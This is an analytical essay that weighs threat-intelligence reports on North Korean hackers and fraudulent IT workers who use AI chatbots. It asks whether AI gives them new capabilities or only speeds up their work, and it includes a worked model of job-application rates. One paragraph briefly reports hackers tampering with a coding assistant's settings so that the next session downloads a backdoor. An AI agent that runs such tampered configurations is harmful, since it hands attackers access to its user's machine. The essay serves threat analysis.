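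Its North Korean cases were less dramatic. UNC1069, a group that steals cryptocurrency, asked Gemini where wallet software keeps its data and used it to write work-related excuses in Spanish for rescheduling meetings. GTIG called this "similar to our findings from January", but didn't say the same of UNC4899, a group that often attacks companies through their suppliers. UNC4899 had used Gemini to research software flaws, and GTIG thought it was probably developing ways to attack web browsers and edge devices, which connect a company's network to the internet. GTIG put this case under the heading "Attempting to Develop Novel Capabilities with AI".

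Other hackers have attacked browsers and edge devices for years, so "novel" here seems to mean new to UNC4899. In January, GTIG was looking for techniques new to everyone. If a capability only has to be new to the person using it, then a worker who can program only with a chatbot's help has a novel capability too.

The wording changed again in February 2026, when Google reported that no state hackers or propagandists had achieved "breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally alter the threat landscape". That is a much stricter standard than novelty, so the finding doesn't contradict what GTIG said in November.

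GTIG had also become better at connecting prompts with attacks. It caught one group, UNC6418, using Gemini to look for email addresses and then sending phishing messages to the same accounts. It did not report a similar match between a cover letter drafted with Gemini and a job application. The job-related queries it reported in February came from UNC2970, the hackers who pose as recruiters.

The strongest North Korean case came in May 2026, when Google reported that the hacking group APT45 had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and check whether published attack code worked. GTIG judged that the resulting collection of attacks "would be impractical to manage without AI assistance". A skilled analyst could do any one of these checks by hand, but a group could hardly do thousands, and at that scale a productivity gain is hard to tell apart from a new capability.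 However, GTIG didn't connect the prompts to a particular break-in.

Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) describes a year in which attackers moved from asking chatbots for help to having AI agents carry out parts of an attack. Google's September 2026 tracker is titled "From Prompting to Autonomy". SecurityWeek's account of the tracker's findings, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, names only one North Korean group, UNC1069, now also called Midnight Neptune, which was using AI to support cryptocurrency theft.

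The same group appears in the tracker of 16 November 2026, in which Google said that AI agents had crossed "a significant threshold". According to Reddy (2026), in *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware*, the group broke into several cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe. EconoTimes' *Suspected North Korean Group Turned Claude Code Settings Into Malware Route* (2026) reports that the hackers got in by inventing recruiters, luring people to fake video-call services and persuading them to run a supposed technical fix. They also changed the settings of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, so that the victim's next session downloaded a backdoor.

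The threshold appears to be a separate discovery by GTIG of a system that someone had set up to look for flaws and attack them with nobody directing it. According to EconoTimes, GTIG was describing how the system was configured and hadn't confirmed that this copy had attacked anyone.

None of these cases involves an IT worker. *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) also mentions hackers impersonating recruiters, but they are trying to break into a company's computers rather than get a paid job there. APT45's thousands of prompts are not evidence that AI helps fake applicants get more interviews. The job queries from 2024 are still the main evidence GTIG has offered on the workers' own use of Gemini.

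The workers may still be using AI even if GTIG no longer reports it. GTIG looks mainly for hackers and propagandists, and its tracker covers new threats, so it has little reason to report more cover letters. The workers may also prefer other chatbots, or have become harder to spot. In May, GTIG described Chinese groups pooling accounts from several AI companies and accessing them through a relay service. If IT workers do the same, GTIG will find it harder to tie their prompts to North Korea.

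### What other companies saw

Companies that can see other stages of the scheme have reported much more. In *How AI services power the DPRK's IT contracting scams* (April 2025), Okta found that the people who help the workers get hired were using AI services to write and test job applications, hold mock interviews, and translate and summarise messages for many personas at once.

The messages may matter more than the letters, because someone who holds four jobs under four names has to remember what each persona has told each colleague. An assistant that keeps track of this could make a fifth job possible. But Okta observed which tools people used and inferred that the tools helped, without a comparison group of workers who didn't use them.

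OpenAI could see the prompts themselves. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2025) reports that OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to write CVs and cover letters and to invent people to give references. Some users, who appeared to have jobs already, asked for help with code and messages to colleagues, and for excuses for avoiding video calls or for logging in from the wrong country. A second OpenAI report, from June 2025, describes attempts to automate CV writing.

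These accounts describe the fraud more completely than GTIG's January report does, but the evidence linking them to North Korea is weaker. OpenAI said in June that it couldn't determine the users' locations or nationalities. It inferred the connection because their behaviour matched what others had reported about the scheme. It also had no employer records to confirm that anyone had been hired.

Microsoft, which tracks the workers as Jasper Sleet, has published the most detail on how they build personas. *AI as tradecraft* (March 2026) reports that workers asked AI tools for lists of names that suited a particular culture and for matching email address formats. They also used the tools to extract the required skills from job postings, then adjusted the persona to fit. They used the Faceswap application to put their own faces into stolen identity documents, and voice-changing software to hide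 their accents in interviews. Sometimes they used the same generated photo, slightly altered, for several personas.

Microsoft mixes these observations with broader claims. For example, it lists live deepfake video among the things threat actors in general do, but not among its specific examples for Jasper Sleet. Microsoft also credits AI with helping workers keep their jobs by translating messages, drafting replies and answering technical questions in fields they don't know. The uses are observations, but the effect on how long workers keep their jobs is an inference, because Microsoft gives no figures for it. Microsoft also acknowledges that many ordinary employees use AI in the same way.

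In April 2026 Microsoft reported that computers it already associated with Jasper Sleet had been reading job postings and submitting applications through Workday, recruitment software that many companies use. This is good evidence that the workers were applying for jobs, but it doesn't show who or what wrote the applications. The requests to Workday don't by themselves prove automation either, because companies' ordinary career sites use the same connection.

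By June 2025, Microsoft had suspended 3,000 Outlook and Hotmail accounts created by the workers, and by March 2026 it reported disrupting "thousands". The number of workers could be much smaller than the number of accounts. If every worker ran 12 personas, like the one Mandiant described, 3,000 accounts would belong to 250 people.

In the latest assessment, *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (October 2026), Microsoft found North Korean groups expanding their use of AI, but "with varying levels of adoption". It would therefore be a mistake to treat the heaviest users as typical.

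Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report: August 2025* describes North Korean IT workers who relied very heavily on Claude to prepare for interviews, write code and communicate with colleagues. Anthropic concluded that they couldn't write basic code or communicate professionally in English without it, but were still passing technical interviews and keeping their jobs. North Korea used to train these workers for years, which limited how many it could place, and Anthropic argued that AI had removed that limit.

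This is the best evidence against the productivity judgement, but it contains two inferences. The first is that the users couldn't have done the work without Claude. Anthropic could see what they asked Claude to do, and very basic questions are a fair sign that someone lacks a skill. But a competent programmer with four jobs would also hand over as much as possible, and one working in an unfamiliar programming language would ask some basic questions. The second inference is that employers were satisfied with the work. Chatbot logs don't show whether a manager was happy with it, and Anthropic relied on public reporting for the claim that such workers hold jobs at Fortune 500 companies.

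### Faster work or a new ability?

GTIG's distinction suits job fraud less well than hacking, where defenders need to know whether an attacker has a technique they haven't prepared for. Most fake job applications fail, so income depends on how many the workers send and how many jobs each can hold. If AI raises both numbers, North Korea earns more money without any new technique.

The answer also depends on whose capability counts. If Anthropic is right, a person who can't program can now hold a programming job, which is a new ability for that person in the ordinary sense. GTIG came close to accepting this for hackers in November 2025, when it wrote that AI tools help less skilled attackers "regardless of technical acumen or language proficiency".

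However, the scheme worked before these tools existed. Mandiant dates the activity to 2018, and the facilitator whose case involved more than 300 US companies started in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT. A chatbot also can't receive a laptop, give fingerprints or open a bank account in somebody else's name. When the fraud spread to new occupations in 2026, the workers still needed false identities and laptop farms, according to The Hacker News' *North Korean Job Fraud Expands Beyond IT Into Healthcare and Sales* (2026).

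Even holding a job without the skills for it isn't new to the scheme, since some workers already pay freelancers to do their work. Claude would be cheaper and faster than a freelancer, and less likely to reveal the scheme. Voice-changing software similarly replaces some of the people workers pay to attend interviews. The savings are real, but workers could already buy this help.

The FBI's October 2026 announcement offers some support for this view, because workers were still paying for that kind of help. If AI had removed the need for skilled labour, they would have little reason to keep sharing their wages. The freelancers may use chatbots too, but the workers would still need the freelancers.

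AI may well give some individuals a new ability, but for the scheme as a whole it looks more like a way to cut costs and do more. That assessment would change if North Korea were placing workers it couldn't have placed before even with paid help. Anthropic thinks this is happening, but its evidence comes from activity on its own chatbot. The move into healthcare and sales could be a sign of it, but workers can also enter a new field by hiring someone who knows it.

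### How much could faster applications matter?

Suppose a worker spends 40 minutes on each job application, 30 of them on drafting and 10 on finding the job and filling in forms. He completes 12 in an eight-hour day. If a chatbot cuts the drafting to 5 minutes, each application takes 15 minutes and he completes 32. If 1% of applications lead to an offer, he can expect one about every three working days instead of every eight.

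All these numbers are invented, but they show how a tool with no new capabilities could multiply the offers by 2.7. The gain is limited because each application still takes 10 minutes of other work. Even if drafting took no time, the worker could complete only 48 applications a day, four times as many as before.

But the offer rate probably wouldn't stay at 1%. It could rise if the chatbot's letters were better than the worker's own. It could also fall, because he would presumably apply for the most suitable jobs first and send the extra 20 applications to worse matches. Honest applicants have chatbots too, so recruiters have more letters to read and less reason to be impressed by a good one. If the rate fell to 0.375%, the 32 applications would produce the same 0.12 offers as the original 12.

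Successful applications also lead to interviews, which take time. If one application in ten led to an hour-long interview, that would add an average of six minutes per application, and the gain would shrink from 2.7 times to about 2.2.

At a 1% offer rate, the worker without a chatbot would already receive 30 offers over 250 working days, more jobs than anyone could hold at once. Either the real rate is far lower, or applications are not the bottleneck and the workers first run out of something else, such as identities, addresses where employers can send laptops, or working hours. If they run out of working hours, AI help after hiring is worth much more to them than faster cover letters, and GTIG's January report had no evidence about that stage.

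### Why growth in cases doesn't settle it

In its *2025 Threat Hunting Report*, the security company CrowdStrike counted about 320 cases of North Korean workers getting jobs at companies in a single year, up 220%, which implies about 100 cases the year before. CrowdStrike also reported that the workers used generative AI throughout hiring and employment, but the two findings together don't show that AI caused the increase.

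CrowdStrike's case count can't support the claim that AI made the workers more productive, because the count could have risen without any use of chatbots. North Korea may have assigned more people to the scheme or recruited more facilitators. CrowdStrike may have had more customers or looked harder for the workers. Employers may also have become better at spotting them, as they may have in Europe.

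Other counts don't show the same jump. The share of malicious insiders in Mandiant's investigations, for example, rose by only one percentage point in 2025. The apparent growth therefore depends heavily on whose count is used, though Mandiant's figure doesn't prove CrowdStrike wrong, because the two companies measure different things over different periods. In its forecast for 2026, Google expected North Korea to "seek to expand IT worker operations", and sending more workers abroad could by itself increase the number of cases.

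Even if AI caused part of the increase, a count of cases can't show how, because investigators would have more to find whether AI helped workers apply for more jobs or keep their jobs for longer.
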